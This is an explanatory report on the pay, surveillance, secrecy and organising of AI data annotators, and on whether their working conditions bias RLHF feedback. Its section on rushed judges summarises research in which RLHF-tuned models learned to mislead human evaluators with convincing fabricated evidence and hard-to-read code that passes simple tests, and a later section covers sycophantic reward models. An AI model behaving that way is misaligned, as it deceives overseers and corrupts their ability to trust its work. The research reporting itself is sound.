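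Respondents were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. At $15 an hour, that is $435 a week, or $22,620 a year for someone who works every week. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, government health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

They also spent time at their computers waiting for tasks to appear. About two-thirds waited at least three hours a week and 26% waited more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Counting the unpaid hours gives a lower rate:

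effective hourly pay = (hourly rate × paid hours) / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A worker who earns $435 for 29 paid hours and works three more unpaid makes about $13.60 an hour. With eight unpaid hours, that falls to about $11.80, 22% below the stated rate. These figures are illustrations, since the median wage and the median hours may belong to different people. They also leave out unpaid training, which workers complained about too. About 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been trained enough to do.

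A union that hopes to recruit these workers has a reason to publicise bad conditions, and people with grievances may be more willing to answer its survey. The results are therefore better evidence of which problems US data workers face than of how common those problems are.

### Pay against local wages

In other countries, researchers have reached annotators in different ways. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues posted their questionnaire as a task on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, in 2024. WageIndicator, which compares wages across countries, ran a voluntary survey with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, and describes it in *Life After Meta* (2026).

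| Place | Who answered | Pay | Local comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 160 data workers | Median of $15 an hour | Federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour |
| Kenya | 57 volunteers | Average of 21,850 shillings a month for women and 26,107 (about $200) for men | 94% of women and 72% of men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs |
| Egypt | 639 platform workers | Average of $1.22 an hour, or $59 a month | National averages of $1.01 an hour and $195 a month |

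The Egyptian workers earned about a fifth more per hour than the national average. Raymond and colleagues stress that the workers earned less than half the monthly minimum wage, but the comparison with a full-time wage is misleading because they worked on the platforms for only about 12 hours a week. Nearly half had made less than $30 in the previous month, while 4% had made more than $300.

Workers also had trouble getting their money. One Egyptian worker said that Clickworker held payments for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that there was then a further wait until the start of the month. One hundred and twenty respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to collect what platforms owed them. Three-quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills.

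Most of the Kenyan workers earned the legal minimum for their hours, although minimum wage law does not cover their work. Only two in ten men and none of the women earned WageIndicator's "Living Tariff", which covers living costs plus expenses that self-employed people must meet themselves, such as insurance, internet and electricity. Women also reported an average of 20 unpaid hours a month.

The survey covered fewer than about 30 people of each sex, so one person's answer changes these percentages by three or four points. It took place just after Meta had ended its contract with Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing firm, and more than 1,000 people had lost their jobs. Those layoffs may partly explain why nine in ten respondents said they were worried about their future.

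Unpaid time appears to be an even bigger problem on global platforms than in the US survey. Fairwork, a research project, found that platform workers spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for jobs and taking tests, according to Outsource Accelerator. In the US example above, three to eight hours of waiting make up 9% to 22% of the working week. The platform workers' average pay was $2.15 an hour. If that average includes unpaid hours, they earned about $2.94 for each paid hour.

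Fairwork's figures cover more than annotation. The 16 platforms it assessed also offer work such as software development and design, according to HRreview's *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds*. Amazon, Upwork and Fiverr dispute the findings and argue that their workers have flexibility and choice.

The evidence for Latin America is thinner. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 annotators, recruited through online worker communities and by asking participants to pass the survey on. Half said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently, and 71% had two or more jobs. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, an annotation company, which may have given her access to workers but also gives her a stake in the industry.

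### The same work at different prices

The Kenyan workers who helped train ChatGPT's toxicity filters earned less than $2 an hour, *TIME* magazine reported in 2023. US contractors received roughly $15 an hour for similar work on ChatGPT, according to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report the Aapti Institute wrote for GIZ, Germany's international development agency. The report also cites more recent cases of data workers in poorer countries earning $1.50 to $2 an hour. It draws on interviews, consultations with workers and organisers, and earlier research, but not on a survey of its own.

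Workers' location can affect their pay even on the same platform. An Egyptian in one of Raymond and colleagues' focus groups said that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. Mushro reports that recordings of Spanish from Spain can pay more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America.

Companies usually defend their rates by comparing them with local minimum wages. That comparison is sensible for a worker in Cairo deciding whether to take a job, and the Egyptian figures suggest that some platform work pays at least that much. But an AI developer gets the same label whether the annotator lives in Cairo or California, so an annotator can earn more than her neighbours and still receive a small fraction of what the client would pay elsewhere.

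The outsourcing firm sets the worker's pay, but its clients limit what it can afford to pay. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva used public records to identify at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Silva wrote the analysis for SOMO, a research organisation that investigates multinational companies. Some suppliers get 14% to 48% of their revenue from a single client, while a client can divide its work among many suppliers, as Amazon appears to do with 18.

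US workers training Google's AI through a supplier called Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after they complained. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had provided roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing alone does not show that the pay rise was the reason. Silva did not have the contracts, so the evidence that clients push down wages is mostly indirect. TELUS, another supplier, has warned investors that the loss of major contracts could lead clients to demand lower prices.

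### How software manages annotators

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some of a manager's job, such as hiring, assigning work and dismissing people. GIZ's *Engineered Precarities* (2026), also by the Aapti Institute, describes how it works in annotation and content moderation.

A new worker submits identity documents, takes tests, and may have to complete unpaid qualifying tasks. The results help determine which work she can do. Her location can affect the pay rates she is offered.

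Some systems put workers in a queue, where a new item appears as soon as they submit the last. Others post tasks for anyone eligible to claim. María, who lives in Caracas and works on Scale AI's platform Remotasks, told Mushro that she logs on at 4 a.m. because the tasks may be gone if she is 15 minutes late. Other companies assign people to projects and leave them "benched" between projects, usually without pay.

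The software may record a worker's speed, accuracy, breaks, mouse movements and keystrokes. One person interviewed for GIZ described a limit of 50 seconds a task, and GIZ reports that some workers must be accurate 98% to 99% of the time. At 50 seconds a task, a worker would complete 576 tasks in eight hours without a break, and could make 11 mistakes under a 98% target or five under a 99% target. Some of what is counted as a mistake may be reasonable disagreement with the answer the client has marked as correct.

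Workers who miss a target can be given a warning, have to work unpaid overtime or lose a bonus. In some jobs bonuses make up 50% to 70% of total pay, so a few errors can greatly reduce a worker's pay. Some companies in the Philippines penalise a whole team when one member falls behind, which gives colleagues a reason to police each other.

The company can close a worker's account if she misses her targets or if its software detects something forbidden, such as a covered camera or a program that disguises her location. Workers often get no clear explanation and have no way to appeal. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an October 2025 AFP article by Rojas, reports that Kenyan workers suddenly lost access to Remotasks in March 2024 and said the platform still owed them money. Scale replied that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed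 tasks.

People still make many of these decisions. At one company, staff assigned the tasks, and GIZ heard of a worker under strain who asked a supervisor for a lighter workload. A human manager can be as harsh as a program, but a worker can explain her situation to a manager. By contrast, another interviewee described content moderators who could not skip any item in their queue.

### Professional annotators

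Professionals earn much more per hour. Rojas found that Outlier, another Scale AI platform, advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes the highest-paid workers.

High hourly rates do not always mean high earnings. Mercor paid its contractors an average of roughly $465 a week in May 2026. That is close to the $435 in the US survey, although many of Mercor's contractors probably worked only a few hours. By August the average may have doubled to about $930.

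*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them") (科技迷M, 2026) presents in Chinese an article about this kind of work by the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers. One of them, whom the article calls Katya, was looking for work after AI had automated much of her field, content marketing. An advertisement offering at least $45 an hour led her to Mercor, where she wrote prompts and rubrics. She enjoyed the work and said it felt like having a real job. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

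Katya later joined an almost identical project that paid $8 an hour less and had harder tasks with the same time limit. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed described projects whose demands grew while pay and time limits shrank. People who agree to speak to a journalist may have worse experiences than most, but one of Mercor's largest projects changed in a similar way.

That project, Musen, was for Meta and employed about 5,000 people at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. Contractors said they had been told it would run until the end of 2025. Mercor ended it in November and offered them a similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21, according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). A contractor would need to work 31% more hours to earn the same. In the offer email, Mercor promised steadier work and a higher weekly limit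 on hours, so some may have been able to make up the difference. According to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Mercor called the reporting "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong, and stressed that its work is temporary.

Mercor has contractors record their hours in Insightful, a monitoring program. Chris, a television writer who spoke to Dzieza, said the program tracked his time to the second and asked whether he was working if he stopped typing for several minutes. He noticed that people who admitted to exceeding a time limit sometimes disappeared from the project. He began reading instructions with the timer off, and when a task took too long, he stopped the timer and finished it for free.

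Mercor, however, says that it normally pays for all legitimate time recorded in Insightful, and that a person reviews the screenshots and activity logs before it withholds any money. Both accounts can be true, because this policy does not cover hours that workers are too frightened to record. On another project, the time allowed for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Someone who still needed eight hours but recorded only three and a half would earn 44% of the advertised rate.

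Companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI, since clients are paying for human expertise. These aims are reasonable, but they do not explain why a time limit should keep falling.

### Secrecy and training a replacement

Managers on these projects refer to the AI company only as "the client". Contractors may guess which company it is, but their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, including colleagues. Under one Mercor agreement, they may say only that they provide expertise in a certain field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Projects have code names, and workers who discuss them online replace these with names of their own, so a project called "Raven" becomes "Poe".

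AI developers have commercial reasons for requiring secrecy agreements. When Meta bought its share of Scale, Google reportedly left Scale partly because it did not want Meta to learn its plans from the data it ordered. But these agreements can also hide poor treatment. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan annotator in Colombia, told Rojas that a former employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work. She could not name the company because she had signed a secrecy agreement.

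Workers who do not know what their labels are for also have trouble deciding whether they object to the work. In the union's US survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. These figures measure workers' fears, and many of the workers had limited information about the systems they were building.

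For some professionals, the fear comes from experience. Chris lost regular work on a television series and later learned that its producers were using ChatGPT to draft episodes. Another writer told Dzieza about an Emmy-winning documentary director who said he had been handed a shovel to dig his own grave. They took the work anyway because they needed the money.

### Disturbing material

The text that Kenyan workers labelled for OpenAI was deliberately disturbing, because a filter needs examples of what it should block. Labelling images can be worse. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, told Rojas that labellers had to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and outline them, with no mental health support. The labels were for training AI to write autopsy reports.

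Chatbot work can involve similar subjects. Workers suing Scale in the United States say they had to talk to a chatbot about how to poison someone or commit suicide. Scale would not comment on the cases, but told Rojas that it always warns workers about such topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

Support of this kind may be hard to use. In Indonesia, according to GIZ, mental health breaks count against a worker's productivity or must be made up with unpaid overtime. Secrecy agreements can also prevent workers from telling their families or therapists what they have seen. The right to stop a task is less useful to workers who think they will lose their place on the project if they use it.

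GIZ describes depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but most of this evidence concerns content moderators, who may see violent material all day. It does not show how common these symptoms are among people who compare chatbot answers, many of which are about recipes or homework. The risk is probably concentrated among annotators who label toxic content or try to get a model to produce it.

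### Flexibility and the companies' replies

Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) gives a much more favourable picture. Scale AI paid for the study and was consulted on the questions, and all 914 respondents were US annotators on its Outlier platform. Combs points out in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says* that Scale also stood to gain from a possible change in US rules that would make it easier to use contractors.

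Oxford Economics emailed the survey to a random selection of Outlier's annotators, which is more likely to produce a typical group than asking for volunteers through a workers' organisation. But people whose accounts Scale had closed may not have been on the list.

In a survey reported by Scale AI, 94% of respondents said extra income had attracted them to annotation work, and 91% cited flexibility. More than half spent under 20 hours a week on annotation. Three-quarters hoped to use the skills they gained in future AI or technology jobs. Two in ten were living with a disability.

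One of the study's main claims is that 94% of annotators have other professional or educational activities. This figure includes retired people, full-time carers and freelancers looking for a job. Only half of respondents had a full-time job, a part-time job or their own business. The study doesn't report hourly pay, so it cannot show whether annotators accept low wages in return for flexibility.

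Its findings are compatible with those of the union, which also reports that workers value flexible and accessible work. A cancelled project may mean a smaller holiday budget for a teacher who annotates in the evenings, but it can prevent someone like Katya from moving into a flat. Work is also less flexible when it is scarce. Katya said she would leave her dinner when a message announced new tasks, because hundreds of people were competing for them.

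Several companies say they have set minimum standards. Appen told Silva it now pays everyone at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale said its safeguards keep earnings at or above that level, and that Remotasks workers choose when and how much they work. Amazon referred to its standards for suppliers. But when Rojas asked Google about GlobalLogic, a subcontractor whose staff had complained about pay, Google said GlobalLogic was responsible as the employer.

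These promises are hard to check. Fairwork had assessed only four of the 30 suppliers Silva identified. Two of the four guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Kanyugi's association disputes Scale's account of its pay, and Rojas reports that some Remotasks jobs paid about one cent for work that could take hours.

Anthropic told Rojas that it requires a rate of at least $16 an hour for data labellers, slightly more than the median in the US survey. If this minimum covers only time spent on tasks, someone paid at that rate for 29 hours, with another eight hours of unpaid waiting, would earn about $12.50 an hour overall.

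## Do working conditions affect the feedback, and so the model?

Suppose an annotator spends the morning labelling descriptions of suicide and the afternoon comparing two chatbot replies to a lonely user, one that comforts the user at once and one that moves quickly to coping strategies and a helpline. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that prolonged strain could push her and her colleagues towards the comforting reply. If so, poor working conditions are a technical problem for AI developers as well as an ethical one.

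Working conditions can affect the model only if they change annotators' judgements in a common direction, because otherwise the changes will largely cancel out over thousands of labels. The changes must also get past the company's quality checks, and the model must then learn them in training. There is good evidence that models learn biases that annotators share, and mixed evidence that conditions change judgements. There is very little evidence on whether strain pushes annotators in a common direction, or whether commercial quality checks would catch the shift if it did.

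### How a small shift could grow

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace the effect with some simple arithmetic. Suppose annotators normally split evenly between the two replies, but 65% choose the comforting one when they are under strain. If a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, the overall share is

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53

Tuning could magnify this small lead, as it does a 60/40 split. If the chatbot originally gave each reply half the time, tuning with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) would make it give the comforting one 77% of the time. These inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured how far strain shifts preferences or how many labels it affects.

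More labels from the same workforce would not remove the shift, because the average would stay at 53%. Checking whether annotators agree would not catch it either. On this pair, two unstrained annotators would agree half the time and two strained ones 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), so a company that selected for agreement would slightly favour the strained annotators. Developers also test reward models on comparisons held out of training, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test cannot reveal the problem if the same workforce made those comparisons.

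### Pay, fatigue and accuracy

Studies have reached conflicting results on whether higher pay improves the quality of crowdsourced data. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which describes a crowdsourcing toolkit, cites some that found it did, one that found it helped only up to a point, and several that found no difference. The type of task may partly explain this. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), the early studies that found no effect used fairly easy tasks. Later researchers chose tasks on which extra time or effort improves the result, and found that financial incentives did raise quality. Comparing two long chatbot answers is probably such a task.

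Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested pay and instructions together. They gave 307 annotators clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard for labelling images. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a clear rule, for example, while a ban on "excessive speed" is a vague standard. Everyone received £4.50, and some people in each group were also offered £3 for accuracy.

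Annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with a vague standard, while the bonus raised accuracy by only 3%. The group with both got about 87% of its labels right, but took 32% longer per image than the group with neither. The researchers concluded that rules were the cheaper way to improve accuracy. But a one-off bonus is not the same as a decent regular wage, and because the base fee was fixed, the experiment cannot show whether paying people by the task makes them rush.

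The evidence on fatigue is thinner. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches. In the late batches, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, mostly because of two annotators, and agreement fell most steeply. They may have been labelling without paying attention, but three people are too few to say much about annotators in general. An ordinary agreement check would also detect this kind of carelessness.

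People change their answers even when their conditions stay the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants went against their usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time. To show that tiredness affects feedback, a study of annotators would have to find more inconsistency than this, or find that the changes tended in one direction.

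Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent annotation can skew feedback in one direction. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency does not explain all of these changes, because some close votes would have flipped whichever annotators they removed. They mention that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but their experiments measured annotators' consistency and did not examine their working conditions.

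### What judges miss in three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is often relevant to debates about rushed annotators, although it tested something slightly different. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork to judge answers to questions about a long passage. The judges saw two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. In another task, ten students had ten minutes each to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

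The researchers compared small models before and after RLHF. The models hardly became more accurate, but the judges approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows how often the judges were wrong overall, and how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the training reward | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
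|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements made without a time limit | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, votes by users of a public chatbot-comparison site | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The tuned reading models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing made-up evidence. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests the judges tried.

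These results do not show that rushed annotators produce misleading models, because the time limits applied to the people who judged the finished models. The model in the first row misled those people badly even though it had learned from unhurried judgements. The study also had no judges without a time limit, so it cannot show how much the three minutes mattered. It is much better evidence that training exploits gaps in the feedback. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of seeming correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

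### Flattery without tired annotators

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether annotators prefer sycophantic replies to truthful ones. They took 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that explained the mistake and one that agreed with it persuasively. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

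The crowdworkers were not allowed to look anything up. This working condition could plausibly matter, since someone who can check a claim depends less on how convincing it sounds. But the researchers did not include a comparison group with internet access. They chose the restriction to learn how well people can supervise a model on unfamiliar subjects.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected from its crowdworkers, and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the better predictors of which reply a worker chose. More recent work suggests that this preference is weaker and less general than many people assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not flattery. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable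 reply to the less agreeable one in three datasets. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the Chatbot Arena website, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset built from deliberately varied replies.

The differences were larger when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The datasets differ in their conversations, people and instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. But it suggests that a company can collect feedback with little bias towards flattery.

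Flattery can also enter training without annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose rubrics stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rubrics that played these values down. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update involved ratings from unpaid users rather than overworked staff. Better conditions for annotators would not have prevented either problem.

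### Workers who ask a chatbot

Low pay per task also gives workers a reason to let a chatbot do the work. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from a language model. They had only 46 summaries, and the task was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

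*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, estimated AI use at about a third. The researchers then tried asking workers not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image so they could not copy the text. Together, these measures cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. The summaries that seemed to come from AI were more alike than the others but kept more of the important terms. They might therefore be welcome to an employer who wants good summaries, but not to one who wants to know how people write.

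Later estimates of AI use by crowd workers vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on two platforms for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They suspected AI use by fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They surveyed only about 50 people on each platform and inferred AI use from signs such as pasted text.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed workers' use of ChatGPT directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The true share of AI-assisted submissions may be higher, because most of the workers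 also used other chatbots.

If ChatGPT made 1% of the workers' choices, the effect on a model would be small. Even if it always chose the opposite of what the worker would have chosen, it would move a 60/40 split by at most one point. But if most of a workforce let ChatGPT choose for them, the developer would be paying for human feedback and getting AI feedback without knowing it.

Checks did little to stop the practice. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and whose instructions clearly banned AI. More than half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other short answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not cover. Higher-paid tasks were somewhat more likely to involve ChatGPT, so higher pay may not discourage its use. However, these were research studies, and companies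 such as Mercor monitor their contractors much more closely.

Sometimes the employer provides the AI suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators. Those shown a model's proposed labels often adopted them, which significantly changed the overall results. The suggestions made the annotators more confident but did not make them faster.

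### An audit of annotators' strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence of strain among people who compare answers is limited, so they propose an audit that outsiders can run on a finished model.

The auditor writes 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: grief or trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline cases such as hints of suicidal thoughts. The model answers each prompt at least five times. Software measures how soon a reply validates the user's feelings, how much of it offers comfort instead of redirecting the user, and how often it uses hedges or clinical language. If strained annotators shaped the model, immediate and unconditional comfort should be concentrated in replies to distressed users, whereas a model trained to be friendly should be warmer in all four groups.

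This test's weakness is that a sensible developer might also want the model to be warmer towards distressed users. According to the paper itself, deliberate design could produce the same pattern, and the audit cannot identify its cause. The proposed pilot would compare three stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model, mainly to check whether the measurements are reliable. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model, so the pilot could not test the effect of strain on human annotators.

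To test that, a company would have to release records that are now private:

- each annotator's choices over time, with the prompts and replies
- how much distressing material the annotator had recently seen, including on other projects
- hours, breaks, workload and access to psychological support
- the dates on which instructions, models or company policies changed

Researchers could then check whether annotators' preference for comforting replies grows with their exposure to distressing material, and whether the preferences of colleagues on the same projects shift together. A stable pattern of choices would count against the hypothesis. A clear trend could still have other causes, such as a change in the mix of prompts, so the paper also suggests comparing people under neutral and stressful conditions. That experiment could harm participants and would need ethical review. A company could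 reduce the risk by randomly giving some of its existing annotators longer breaks or fewer distressing prompts.

### Better conditions or better instructions?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that fair pay, psychological support and limits on exposure might make feedback more reliable. This is plausible, but the best-measured improvements come from task design. In the experiment by Laux and colleagues, clear rules helped far more than a bonus. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially when their training comparisons had been verified and followed a clear protocol. People with AI help also produced better data than people without it, particularly on questions with objective answers.

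The two explanations overlap, because instructions, training and time are working conditions too. Many US data workers say they regularly get tasks they have not been trained to do, and some annotators elsewhere have less than a minute for each task. In the image experiment, annotators had trouble labelling 22% fewer images when they had clear rules, so the rules made the job easier as well as improving the data. But following the rules took time, so a company that adds rules without relaxing its time limits may lose some of the benefit.

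More accurate feedback makes a model safer only where there is a correct answer. There is no correct answer to how quickly a chatbot should turn from comforting a grieving person to giving advice. Clearer rules would help less in such cases, and annotators' strain could matter more and be harder to detect. There is a reasonable safety case for giving annotators more time, better training and the means to check facts. The safety case for higher pay alone is weaker, though workers' claim to fair pay does not depend on safety.

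## What have organising, lawsuits and new labour law changed?

Data workers have formed associations, gone on strike and filed legal complaints to seek better pay and conditions, and governments have agreed new rules for work arranged through platforms. Annotators have gained little so far from these efforts or the new rules. The clearest win was a pay rise for some of the people who rated Google's AI, and Google ended the supplier's contract about a year later. The new international treaty on platform work cannot take effect before June 2027, and only four of the 27 EU countries met the December 2026 deadline for the EU's own rules.

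### Associations, unions and strikes

Annotators are hard to organise because many work alone at home and have signed agreements not to discuss their projects. At an online meeting in late November 2026, someone asked how to start organising when there was no community to join. An experienced data worker from Venezuela replied that the main thing was to break the isolation by talking to people and collecting information.

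The meeting launched Data Workers United, an international network, and drew more than a hundred people, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* ("Data Workers Behind AI Join Forces"; Dachwitz, 2026). Data workers from several countries set up the network with the Distributed AI Research Institute, a research collective, and Superrr, a Berlin nonprofit. Its money comes from a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Data Workers United is too new to have results, but it plans to offer training and support in labour disputes over the next two years and hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027.

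Kenya's Data Labelers Association is more established. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job secretly writing the messages of AI sex chatbots. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. Its visible achievements so far are members, publicity and evidence, including the pay survey it ran with WageIndicator.

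The Alphabet Workers Union supported the raters at Appen, who won a pay rise of 45%. When Google ended Appen's contract in 2024, it said the work would go to "new suppliers". The union predicted a "devastating impact" on the raters. Appen then cut its costs by $13.5 million and laid off at least 100 of its own employees, but Silva could not establish how many raters lost work. Whatever Google's reasons, workers keep a raise from a supplier only while the supplier has the client's contract.

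GlobalLogic, another of Google's suppliers, dismissed workers who had been improving Google's Gemini models and AI search features. Media reports in September 2025 said the dismissals came after the workers had raised concerns about pay and conditions. Google says GlobalLogic is responsible as the employer, but that does not explain the dismissals, and Silva gives no explanation from GlobalLogic. The timing is consistent with either retaliation or an ordinary reduction in work. Evidence of how GlobalLogic chose whom to dismiss would help to show which it was.

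In January 2026, workers went on strike at the Dublin offices of Covalen, an outsourcing firm that trains AI and does other work for Meta. They wanted Covalen to recognise their union, raise wages and improve leave and redundancy terms. Silva reports these demands but no settlement.

Covalen's workers shared an employer and a workplace, which gave them an advantage over most platform annotators. Staff in Germany at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus have the same advantage, and have set up works councils, elected bodies that represent employees to management. Workers elsewhere may have less protection when they organise. Only one of the four suppliers that Fairwork had assessed protected freedom of association.

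### Are freelance annotators really employees?

An independent contractor usually has no right to a minimum wage, sick pay or paid leave. A company misclassifies an annotator if it calls her a contractor but controls her work as an employer would. Former annotators sued Scale AI and Surge AI in California in 2024 and 2025, alleging that the companies had misclassified them.

Scale treats the people on its Remotasks platform as contractors and stresses that they choose their own hours. Workers with that freedom can still be closely supervised. On some projects, Outlier captures an image of the worker's screen about once a minute. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Outlier's notice about this monitoring, which warns that an automated detection can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. The result of a misclassification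 claim therefore depends on how much weight the local law gives to flexible hours and to close supervision.

Many annotators have too little at stake to sue alone. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in India who said he compared chatbot answers on Outlier for about five hours a day over three days. He had earned roughly $20 to $30 when Outlier suspended his account for breaking its policy, and he says he was never paid. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. Thousands of similar claims might be worth pursuing together, but some contracts prevent this. Intercept Brasil reported in 2024 that one platform used by Google made workers give up the right to collective legal action.

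Workers' wins against a platform or outsourcing firm may not affect the AI developer. Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Nairobi that has worked for Meta and OpenAI, has faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and the trauma of viewing graphic material, according to Koebler. Meta has argued that it was not responsible for the conditions of Kenyan workers hired through an intermediary, and Google has also denied that it has an employer's responsibility for data workers.

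### The data-protection complaints against Scale AI

Other workers have turned to privacy law, which protects people whether or not they are employees. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Each concerns one Outlier worker. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) sets out the group's case. Scale rejects it, but its own policies describe some of the disputed practices.

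| What noyb alleges | What Scale's policies disclose |
|---|---|
| Trackers linked to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook collected data while people worked | Scale uses cookies and similar tools, and shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing |
| Workers had to pass repeated face and identity checks run by a company called Persona | Scale may collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and may keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact |
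| Scale did not answer workers who asked for their own data | Nothing that settles whether it answered these requests |

The French complaint also alleges that one tracking tool recorded cursor movements and typing, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, obtains workers' consent, and needs the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately.

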